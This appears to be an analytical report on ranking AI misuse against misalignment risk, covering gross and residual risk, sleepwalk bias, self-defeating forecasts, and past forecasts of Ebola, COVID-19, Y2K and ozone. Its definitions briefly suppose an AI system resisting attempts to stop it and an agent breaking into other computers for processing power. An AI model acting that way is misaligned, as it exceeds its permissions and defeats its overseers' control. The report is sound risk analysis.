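# Sleepwalk Bias and the Expected Response to AI Dangers: Ranking Misuse and Misalignment

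## Gross risk, residual risk and why the difference can change a ranking

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. Terrorists might use an AI system to help make a biological weapon. An AI system might pursue an aim that nobody gave it and resist attempts to stop it. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and staff for preventing such events, so they need to rank the risks to decide which to tackle first.

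Which AI risk ranks highest can depend on whether the forecaster accounts for society's reaction. The forecaster can estimate how likely each catastrophe would be if nobody did anything more to prevent it. Or they can first predict what governments, firms and the public will do once they notice the danger, and then estimate the risk that remains.

This report uses four terms to distinguish the methods. *Gross risk* is the probability of a catastrophe if no one takes further steps against it. A *response* is any action that governments, firms or the public take because people have noticed the danger, and that lowers the risk. The *mitigation share* is the fraction of the gross risk that the response removes, and *residual risk* is the probability that remains.

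Suppose a town opens a fast road beside a school. The gross risk is the chance that a car kills a pupil in the next ten years if nobody changes anything, say 4%. But parents complain, the council lowers the speed limit and paints a crossing, and teachers give road safety lessons. If the chance is then 1%, that is the residual risk, and the response has removed 75% of the gross risk, which is its mitigation share. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a national example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom rose and later fell, and they credit the fall to speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians.

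A response can act at several points on the way to harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company can prevent some attempts by making staff contact details harder to find, defeat others by training staff to recognise the emails, and reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents on its servers. The model's developer can act earlier by training the model to refuse such requests. When measures work in sequence, the fractions they let through multiply. If three measures each stop half of what reaches them, one eighth gets through, and the mitigation share is 87.5%.

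An estimate of risk can fall because people responded to the danger or because the gross risk was overestimated, and only the first kind of fall belongs in the mitigation share. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, separates two such reasons why the risk from climate change looks lower than it once did. People cut emissions below the path they would otherwise have taken, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found evidence that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which means the risk had been lower all along.

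### Misuse and misalignment

*Misuse* is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, which may be working as its developer designed it and doing what its user wants. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) is misaligned if it breaks into other computers to get more processing power for an assignment, even if the person who set the assignment meant no harm.

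The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines a little differently. It uses the term "malicious use", and its definition of misalignment includes conflicts with human values and norms as well as with intentions. It places the loss of human control over AI among "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability, and has a third category, systemic risks, for effects such as disruption of the labour market. Misuse and misalignment therefore do not cover every risk. For example, a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine through plain error fits neither.

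Misuse and misalignment can also share a cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists "dangerous capabilities" separately from weapons and cyberattacks, because an AI system's skill at hacking, for example, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. This matters for a ranking because a measure that keeps the skill out of the system lowers both risks, while a police operation against a criminal gang lowers only the risk from misuse.

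Comparing the two probabilities also assumes that the catastrophes would be about equally bad. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of probability and severity. If one catastrophe would kill a thousand times as many people as the other, it could rank first even if it were much less likely.

### When the order reverses

The arithmetic is short:

$$\text{residual risk} = \text{gross risk} \times (1 - \text{mitigation share})$$

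Here is an invented example.

| | Gross risk | Mitigation share | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Misalignment | 6% | 50% | 3% |

Misuse ranks first before the response and second after it. For the general case, let $G_1$ be the larger gross risk and $G_2$ the smaller, with mitigation shares $m_1$ and $m_2$. The order reverses when $G_1(1-m_1) < G_2(1-m_2)$. As long as the response does not eliminate the smaller risk altogether, this is the same as

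$$\frac{1-m_1}{1-m_2} < \frac{G_2}{G_1}$$

The left side is the ratio of the fractions of each risk that remain after the response. In the example, it is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, which is less than the right side, 0.6, so the order reverses.

If both risks have the same mitigation share, the left side equals 1 and the order cannot change, however strong the response. A reversal requires a larger mitigation share for the larger risk, but that may not be enough. If mitigation removes 50% of the misalignment risk, it must remove more than 70% of the misuse risk to reverse the order. At 65%, misuse would still lead, by 3.5% to 3%. A wider initial gap makes the condition harder to meet. If misuse began ten times as likely as misalignment, mitigation would have to remove more than 95% of the misuse risk, with misalignment's share still at 50%.

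The same increase in mitigation also reduces residual risk by a larger proportion when mitigation is already strong. Raising the mitigated share from 90% to 95% halves the residual risk, while raising it from 10% to 15% lowers it by about 6%. Two forecasters who agree that society will react forcefully to misuse can therefore still disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the greater risk.

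### Complications

A "gross" risk estimate usually already accounts for existing defences. Laws, police forces and hospitals make a catastrophic attack less likely today, and a forecaster who asks what will happen "if nothing changes" assumes they all stay in place. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates with and without mitigation. They defined business as usual as organisations and governments keeping up their existing practices but adding no new measures specific to AI.

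The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to choose a baseline when about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems in 1986 and 1987. The ecological volume of the resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), ranked risks "under existing levels of control". It put active hazardous waste sites in the lowest of six groups, partly because the country already controlled them well. Removing those controls because of the low rank would have brought the danger back.

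Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, explained the choice from inside the agency. The managers wanted to know what work remained, so they excluded risks that EPA's programmes had already removed or would remove once polluters fully complied with existing rules. They also left out how controllable each risk was, so the results could not serve directly as a list of priorities. Morgenstern added that this omission made the exercise less threatening to the participants.

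EPA's advisers called these figures "residual risks" because they describe the risk that remains under current controls. But the figures have much the same baseline as the AI experts' business-as-usual estimates, and both are gross risks by the definitions above, because neither counts any step beyond the rules and practices already in place. Mixing up the baselines leads to double counting. Suppose misuse would have a 20% probability with no defences, existing defences cut this to 10%, and new measures will cut it to 2%. Together, the defences remove 90% of the original 20%. A forecaster who applies that 90% reduction to the 10% figure counts the existing defences twice and gets 1% instead of the correct 2%.

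Larger and more visible dangers also tend to attract more effort to reduce them. Morgenstern wrote that when EPA began work in 1970, the most pressing problems were obvious ones, such as soot and raw sewage, and that the country did much to reduce them. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) observed that the most obvious controls had already been applied to the most obvious problems. The remaining problems were more complex and harder to see.

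Because of this correlation, multiplying an average danger by an average response can give a badly wrong answer. Imagine a danger whose gross risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, an average of 10%. If it is small, few people notice and the response removes 10% of it. If it is large, the public takes fright and the response removes 90%. The average mitigation share is 50%, so the averages suggest a residual risk of 5%. But both cases leave 1.8%, and 1.8% is the right figure. Now reverse the pattern, so that the large danger is hidden and meets the weak response. The averages stay the same, and the residual risk is 8.2%. In symbols, with $R$ for residual risk,

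$$E[R] = E[G]\,(1 - E[m]) - \operatorname{Cov}(G, m)$$

where $E$ is an average over the possible cases and the covariance is positive when greater danger goes with a stronger response.

A high gross risk may or may not fall much under mitigation. In the estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected, the risks with the highest starting figures tended to fall furthest, though a high figure has more room to fall. EPA's ecologists put ozone depletion and global warming in their top group, but judged that controlling them effectively would need international cooperation that was very hard to obtain. They also warned that low-level damage spread over a large area can be difficult to detect and trace to a cause, which delays control.

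Past spending is a poor guide to the correlation between risk and response. The EPA Science Advisory Board found little relation between the resources the agency devoted to a problem and the risk it posed. The board blamed a structure in which each office carried out its own laws and nobody compared the problems. That may well be right, but a well-funded programme that works also leaves a small risk behind, so high spending on a small current risk can mean either that the effort was wasted or that it succeeded.

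A response can fail or come too late. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were common knowledge. They say action on AI depends on a shared understanding of what to do, on institutions with the money and skill to do it, and often on agreement between countries. Some technical safeguards are also fragile. A small team with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can sometimes remove these safeguards cheaply. Even rules that a government has adopted may achieve less than intended. Morgenstern noted that EPA had to allow for a gap between what its regulations required and what states and companies did.

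The mitigation share should therefore account for the chance that the response fails. Suppose the response to misuse in the earlier example has a 75% chance of removing 80% of the risk and otherwise removes nothing. The expected share drops to 60%, the residual risk rises to 4%, and misuse ranks first again.

Other responses shift harm from one area to another. Morgenstern described environmental statutes whose controls on pollution in one medium, such as air, moved it to another, such as water. Someone measuring only air pollution would have counted this as a success. The same could happen with misuse and misalignment. If companies responded to AI-assisted hacking by giving autonomous AI defenders wide access to their networks, misuse might fall while a misaligned system gained more opportunities to do harm. A fair comparison would include that added danger in misalignment's residual risk.

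A response can increase the danger it aims to reduce. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI tools for finding software flaws help defenders fix them but may also help attackers exploit them. If attackers gain more than defenders, the mitigation share is negative and the residual risk is higher than the gross risk.

All of this assumes that forecasters consider the response. *Sleepwalk bias*, a term from Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), is the suspected tendency of forecasters to underestimate how much people will act to avert a danger. The bias would make forecasts too pessimistic, but it can change a ranking only if the overlooked response would reduce the risks by different proportions. Suppose forecasters put misuse at 10% and misalignment at 6%. If they overlooked a response that would halve both risks, the correct figures would be 5% and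 3%, and misuse would still rank first. If the response would instead remove 80% of the misuse risk and 50% of the misalignment risk, the correct figures would be 2% and 3%, and misalignment should rank first.

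## How a forecast of danger can leave out the response

Stefan Schubert introduced the idea of sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. His examples include predictions about the Y2K computer bug and Karl Marx's prediction of a bloody revolution, which assumed that the ruling classes would fail to avert it. He thinks that in most such cases a catastrophe was possible and people prevented it.

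He suggests two causes for the bias. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, so forecasters may be tempted to leave the reaction out. Someone who sees a river rise by ten centimetres a day can quickly calculate when it will top its banks. To predict whether the town will flood, they must also guess when the residents will notice, who will pay for sandbags and whether the next town downstream will object.

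The other cause is confusion between predictions and warnings. A *prediction* is a statement of what will happen given all expected responses, while a *warning* is a statement of what will happen unless people act. "The river will flood the town on Friday" could be either. If the town builds a wall and stays dry, the prediction was wrong, but the warning may have been right. Schubert thinks people often shift between the two meanings, so their statements sound too pessimistic when read as predictions.

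The two causes call for different corrections. A forecaster who only extended the trend has a mistaken belief about the future, but one who meant to warn may have an accurate belief, and the reader has mistaken the warning for a prediction. Confusing the two can also distort a ranking of risks. If one expert's 10% for misuse is a warning and another's 3% for misalignment is a prediction, the first figure is a gross risk, before any response, and the second is a residual risk, after the expected response.

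Forecasters may also have a motive for not distinguishing conditional warnings from flat predictions. As Schubert points out, "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" is a weak call to action, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on his, describes a similar problem for climate scientists. If their public forecasts include the emissions cuts they expect, they may calm the worries driving those cuts. The post offers this as a reason scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers.

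### How far the argument goes

Schubert calls sleepwalk bias a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to worry less about threats to humanity's survival. He thinks the bias is common, so the people who study such threats may well share it. But they have thought about the subject for a long time, and he allows that they may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also warns against cutting back on prevention, because optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. People who hear that others will deal with a danger may not act themselves.

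A reader of the post compared the argument with a bolder one by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*. According to Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters", humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His evidence includes the famine Thomas Malthus predicted, global nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the US national debt. If the law were true, the mitigation share for every slow and visible danger would be 100%, and only fast or hidden dangers would need ranking.

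A single slow, visible disaster that people failed to avoid would refute Adams's law, and other readers offered climate change as an example. They also questioned the cases where he said people had avoided disaster. Malthus described what would happen if population grew without limit, which is closer to a warning than a prediction. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised nearly everyone, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. Some of the dangers he listed may never have been as large as people feared.

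Schubert's claim is harder to refute because it concerns the average error in forecasts. One reader listed disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied such things happen. A disaster counts against his claim only if forecasters had expected people to prevent it, and even then it must be weighed against forecasts that erred the other way. Another reader proposed collecting a representative sample of predictions and checking how they turned out, but admitted this would be hard.

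### When people are likelier to sleepwalk

In an addition to the post, Schubert listed five conditions that make it likelier that people really will sleepwalk into a disaster:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. He cites the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can).
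- People can observe the danger, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way. The powers of 1914 were in conflict. With climate change, each country gains from the others' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

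The first three conditions mostly concern whether people notice the danger in time, and the last two whether they can then do anything about it. The response to a well-known danger can therefore still be weak.

Schubert also guesses that forecasters distinguish too little between dangers that people will probably handle and dangers that they will not. This matters more for a ranking than the average bias does. Suppose two dangers have gross risks of 10% and 6%, and the response will remove 90% of the first and 10% of the second. A forecaster who expects it to remove 40% of each will predict residual risks of 6% and 3.6%. The true figures are 1% and 5.4%, so the forecaster ranks the two dangers in the wrong order.

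Telling this forecaster about sleepwalk bias would not help much, because raising both shares to 50%, the true average, would leave the ranking as wrong as before. The forecaster has to model the response to each danger separately to rank the dangers correctly, as Schubert recommends.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can overlook how other people will respond to a danger, but the forecast can also help cause that response. Social scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

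The sociologist Robert Merton described the best-known version in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He wrote that public beliefs about a social situation become part of the situation, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy". It is now more often called a *self-defeating prediction*, one that becomes false because people hear it and act on it.

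Merton noted that whoever spread the rumour could point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right. Self-defeating predictions create the reverse problem, because a person who raises a justified alarm can look foolish when people act on it and the disaster does not happen.

Some economists thought this problem made accurate public forecasts impossible. Oskar Morgenstern (not the EPA official) argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts that year. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

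They answer that the forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let $x$ be the announced probability of an event and $R(x)$ the true probability once people have reacted to the announcement. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the forecast is accurate when $R(x) = x$. The true probability cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if $R$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the true probability must equal the announced one for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

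### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a gross risk of 50%, and people respond more strongly the higher the probability they hear. If a forecaster announces $x$, the response removes a fraction $1.5x$ of the risk, up to a maximum of all of it. The true probability is then

$$R(x) = 0.5\,(1 - 1.5x)$$

for any announcement up to two thirds, and zero above that.

| Announced probability | Mitigation share | True probability |
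|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 42.5% |
| 12.5% | 18.8% | 40.6% |
| 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

A forecaster who announces 50% is right if this is a warning, since 50% is the probability without a response. As a prediction it is far too high, because people respond to the announcement and cut the risk to 12.5%. If the forecaster announces 12.5% instead, fewer people are alarmed and the risk goes back up to 40.6%. An announcement of 10% is also too low because it weakens the response, which illustrates Schubert's point about optimistic predictions.

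A forecast $x$ matches its own result when $x = 0.5(1 - 1.5x)$. This gives $1.75x = 0.5$, so the only consistent forecast is about 28.6%.

A forecaster who does not know the formula might still find the answer by trial and error, each time announcing the probability that resulted from the previous announcement. Starting from 50%, the sequence runs 12.5%, 40.6%, 19.5%, 35.4%, 23.5%, and converges on 28.6%. This resembles how computer scientists retrain a predictive model on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a model's predictions change the data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use, so that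 retraining would leave it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. For a single probability scored by its squared error, a change of one percentage point in the forecast must move the true probability by less than one point. In the example it moves by 0.75 points. If people reacted twice as strongly, so that the response removed a fraction $3x$ of the risk, it would move by 1.5 points. A forecast of 50% would then reduce the true probability to zero, a forecast of zero would bring it back to 50%, and the forecasts would alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 20% would still be consistent, but a forecaster who started at 50% would never reach it this way.

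Trial and error also needs repeated trials. A bank can adjust its forecasts over thousands of loans, but nobody can adjust a forecast of human extinction by observing repeated extinctions, so the forecaster has to know in advance how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani, whose forecaster must even know how far the public will believe the forecast. In the example, if people are only half as responsive because many of them distrust the forecaster, the consistent forecast rises from 28.6% to 36.4%.

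Even a forecaster who knew all this might hesitate to announce 28.6%, since announcing 50% would leave the danger less than half as likely. The accurate forecast is not the safest one here, so someone who cares mainly about safety has a reason to exaggerate. But the advantage may not last, because the response will weaken if the public notices that the forecasts are always too high and starts to discount them.

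### When no consistent forecast exists

The proof fails if the reaction to the forecast has a sudden jump. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the government acts only when the forecast is 20% or more. No single forecast can then be correct, because any number below 20% leads to inaction and a true probability of 50%, while any number from 20% up leads to action and a true probability of 5%.

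How often this happens is disputed. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* called such cases pathological and quite unlike forecasts of, say, degrees of warming. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Thresholds are also common in practice. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to pupils whose predicted results fall below a fixed cut-off.

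Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the jump. If the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10% and 30%, the chance of action rises smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of about 22.3% is then consistent, because it gives a 61.5% chance of action, and averaging over action and inaction gives a 22.3% chance of disaster.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can also deal with a known threshold by choosing the forecast at random. In the example, the forecaster could announce a figure just under 20% one third of the time and exactly 20% the rest of the time. The probability of disaster would then be 50% a third of the time and 5% otherwise, which averages 20% and matches the forecasts. But every individual forecast would be badly wrong, and a third of the time the forecaster would have talked the government out of acting. Perdomo stresses that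 forecasts can match outcomes on average and still be undesirable, and in one of his examples such forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Conditional forecasts

A simpler solution is to give a separate probability for each possible response. The forecaster can announce that the probability is 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. The announcement may change what the government does, but that would not make either figure false, because each one already specifies the response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this approach for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It lets a forecaster sound the alarm and still be accurate, without presenting a warning as a prediction of what will happen.

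Conditional forecasts are also more useful for deciding whether to act. Acting only when the overall forecast reaches 20% is a poor rule for a government, since the forecast may be low because forecasters expect the government to act. The two conditional forecasts show that action would reduce the probability of harm by 45 percentage points, and the government can compare that reduction with the cost of acting.

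Governments are more likely to act when a danger is serious, so an expert asked "How likely is a disaster if governments take strong action?" may imagine a world where the danger has turned out to be severe, and give a high figure. That would make the action look less effective than it is. To avoid this, the question should specify that the danger stays the same and only the response changes.

Conditional forecasts also don't give the residual risk unless someone estimates how likely each response is. If the government has an 80% chance of acting, and the risk is 5% if it acts and 50% if it doesn't, the residual risk is 0.8 × 5% plus 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Publishing the 80% estimate could change the chance of action. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do their part when they expect others not to, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. If they heard that action was likely,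 hermits would do less and trackers would join in. A forecast that society will sleepwalk could likewise be self-defeating among hermits, who would act, and self-fulfilling among trackers, who would not.

Finally, observers can test only one of the two conditional forecasts. If the government acts and no disaster follows, they can't see what would have happened without the action, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the 50% figure was sound or wildly exaggerated.

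## What past forecasts of disaster show

Comparing past forecasts with later events can help show whether forecasters overlook the response to a danger. This requires knowing what the forecasters predicted, what response they assumed, what people then did, and what happened. There are good records of all four for an epidemic in West Africa.

### Ebola in 2014

On 22 March 2014, Guinea reported 49 cases of Ebola, an often fatal virus that spreads through contact with body fluids. By the end of August, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014) that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting. All three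 countries together recorded about 28,600 cases in the whole epidemic.

The model was a spreadsheet that tracked people from infection to recovery or death. Patients isolated in a treatment unit or at home infected fewer than one other person each on average, so isolating enough patients would shrink the epidemic. In Liberia, only about 18% of patients were isolated. Meltzer and colleagues adjusted the model until it matched the cases reported so far, then used it to project future cases if conditions stayed the same.

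Most of the 550,000 projected cases come from compounding. The model put Liberia at about 6,000 cases and Sierra Leone at about 2,000 by the end of September, with cases doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. At the middle of each range, another 112 days of growth gives about 525,000 cases. If Liberia's cases had doubled every 35 days instead, the total would be about 74,000. A moderate change in the speed of spread therefore makes a very large difference four months later, whether the change comes from a response or from an error in the original estimate.

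In the same paper's much more hopeful scenario, the share of patients in treatment units rises from 10% to 25%, and the share isolated at home or in the community rises from 8% to 45%. By late December, 70% of patients are isolated, and by 20 January the epidemic is almost over. Meltzer and colleagues also estimated the harm from delay, using a version in which 70% of patients are in treatment units 90 days after the effort begins.

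| Start of the effort | Highest number of new cases a day, up to 20 January 2015 |
|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 |
| 23 October | 4,178 |
| 22 November | 10,184 |

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates, including the headline figure of 1.4 million, "a warning and a call to action". Governments had just promised to support the measures in the hopeful scenario, and the paper's opening summary describes the higher projections as "very unlikely" once those measures were in place. But as The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* pointed out, the worst case was the one that made the news.

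In Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, Meltzer explained why he had left the response out of the model. Adding 100 treatment units to the model took two lines of code, he said, but building them and making them work was much harder. This is close to the first cause Schubert suggests for sleepwalk bias, except that Meltzer knew what he was leaving out and said so.

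Comparing 1.4 million with 28,600 also exaggerates the error, because only the larger number includes unreported cases. The projection for reported cases alone was 550,000, which is still 19 times too high.

### How much of the gap was the response?

Liberia's government declared a state of emergency over Ebola in August 2014, and burial teams began removing infectious bodies. The United States sent about 3,000 troops to build treatment centres and train staff. Ordinary people also changed their habits. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites a study of patients exposed to the virus at funerals. Of those who answered, 65% had touched the corpse, but that share fell significantly after October.

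The American-built Ebola treatment centres in Liberia were the most expensive part of the response, and they mostly came too late. Cases had dropped steeply by the time the first one opened in November, and several never treated an Ebola patient. Many officials thought the centres helped much less than the cheap measures residents took themselves, according to a New York Times report summarised in KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*. Earlier treatment beds did help. One centre in Lofa County grew from 10 beds to 100 during the summer, and *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that isolating patients there reduced the number of people they infected by about two thirds.

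The CDC model had projected about 23,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014 if nothing changed, but the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases since 23 September, about a seventh of the difference. Isolation in the community and safer burials must account for more of it, but some of the difference was unrelated to any response.

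*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) reports that local outbreaks never grew as fast as the national totals suggested. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large intervention. The paper attributes this partly to people's precautions and partly to clustering. More than 70% of infections may have passed between members of a family or extended family. This clustering would have slowed the epidemic even if nobody had reacted, because the virus soon ran short of new people to infect.

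The correction for unreported cases was probably too high as well. Meltzer and colleagues had multiplied reported cases by 2.5, a factor they based on the number of hospital beds in use on a single day. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2 for Sierra Leone.

The projections may have helped prevent the outcome they forecast. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist advising the World Health Organization, told The Economist that one purpose of such figures was to wake up the world, and Chowell and colleagues think the grim estimates probably set off the strong international response. But President Obama announced the American deployment ten days before the CDC published its paper, although officials may have seen earlier projections. And if local people did most to bring the epidemic under control, the foreign aid that the projections encouraged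 can explain only part of why the projections were wrong.

Earlier that year, many people had made the opposite mistake and expected too much of the response. On 31 March the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the Ebola outbreak was unprecedented. Governments and aid agencies still expected to end it within months, after a few hundred cases, as they usually had before, but the response proved too slow and too small.

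### COVID-19 with and without a change in behaviour

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States from an unmitigated COVID-19 epidemic. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* also quotes the team's figures for a partly mitigated epidemic, which were about half as high. The team said at least some people would probably react, so the larger figures were warnings too.

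Individuals reacted as well as governments. Many stayed at home before anyone ordered them to, because they had read about crowded hospitals or knew someone who was ill. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* admits missing this and therefore expecting too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns. Schubert replied that this mistake looked like sleepwalk bias.

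Modellers can include such caution by letting transmission fall as deaths rise. A simple version is

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0}{1 + \zeta d}$$

where $\beta_0$ is the rate of transmission when nobody is worried, $d$ is the number of deaths a day and $\zeta$ measures how strongly people react. If $\zeta$ is 0.05, then 20 deaths a day halve transmission.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted this model and two similar ones to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. All three fitted better than a model with constant transmission in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model overestimated how many people would eventually catch the virus but underestimated how contagious it was. This is probably because the death counts already reflected people's caution. A modeller who leaves out that caution has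 to attribute the slower growth to a less contagious virus, and the model then omits the further caution that would slow the epidemic as deaths mount. Ignoring people's response can therefore lead forecasters to underestimate a danger while overestimating the harm it will do.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, examined 490,210 forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 deaths from 61 models. They could find only one model in which policy tightened automatically as deaths rose. They then built a simple model in which fear of death reduces transmission. It beat the median of all the models' forecasts, but without that effect it did worse than most of the individual models. They had the advantage of knowing roughly how the pandemic had gone when they built it.

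Rahmandad and colleagues also found that many models did worse than a forecast that deaths would stay at their current level. People grow careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, which tends to keep deaths level. Leaving out this behaviour can therefore make a forecast too optimistic as well as too gloomy. A forecaster who extends a falling curve without allowing for people relaxing will predict too few deaths.

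That may be part of what happened in the spring of 2020. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts in April, during the first lockdown. Their median forecast was 30,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom by the end of the year, but the official count was 75,346. The median forecast among 2,086 members of the public was 20,000. American experts surveyed between March and May also guessed too low. According to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, their combined forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000 deaths, while the reported total was 336,802. Their uncertainty ranges did include that total.

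Another survey asked people to forecast the response itself. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports the answers that British healthcare workers and members of the public gave in March 2020, hours before the prime minister announced the first closures. Nearly 10% thought there would never be a lockdown, and another 57% expected one lasting four weeks at most. The restrictions lasted two and a half months and returned in November. Two thirds of the respondents underestimated the response, as sleepwalk bias predicts. But 78% thought the virus would disrupt their daily lives for less than six months, so most respondents also underestimated the danger. These errors partly cancel out, so someone who makes both can forecast the final harm about right by luck.

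### Y2K and the ozone layer

Many old computer systems stored only the last two digits of the year, so the year 2000 would look like 1900. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70%, because he expected many of the repairs to come too late. Unlike CDC's worst case, this was a prediction, and it took into account how people would respond. By common estimates, governments and companies spent $300 billion or more on repairs. No such recession occurred, but there were scattered failures. In Sheffield, England, for example, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

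People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from such evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that organisations could have fixed many systems more cheaply after they failed. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old, custom-written software, and that because they started late, they could learn from others and use products that manufacturers had already corrected.

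The dispute illustrates what writers on disasters call the *preparedness paradox*: the better people prepare for a danger, the more exaggerated it looks afterwards. A quiet New Year's Day therefore doesn't show whether the programmers' work prevented a disaster.

The evidence is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. Assuming steady CFC emissions, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost, and in 1984 it lowered that estimate to 2% to 4%. The forecasters had underestimated the danger itself, because in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that none of the models had predicted.

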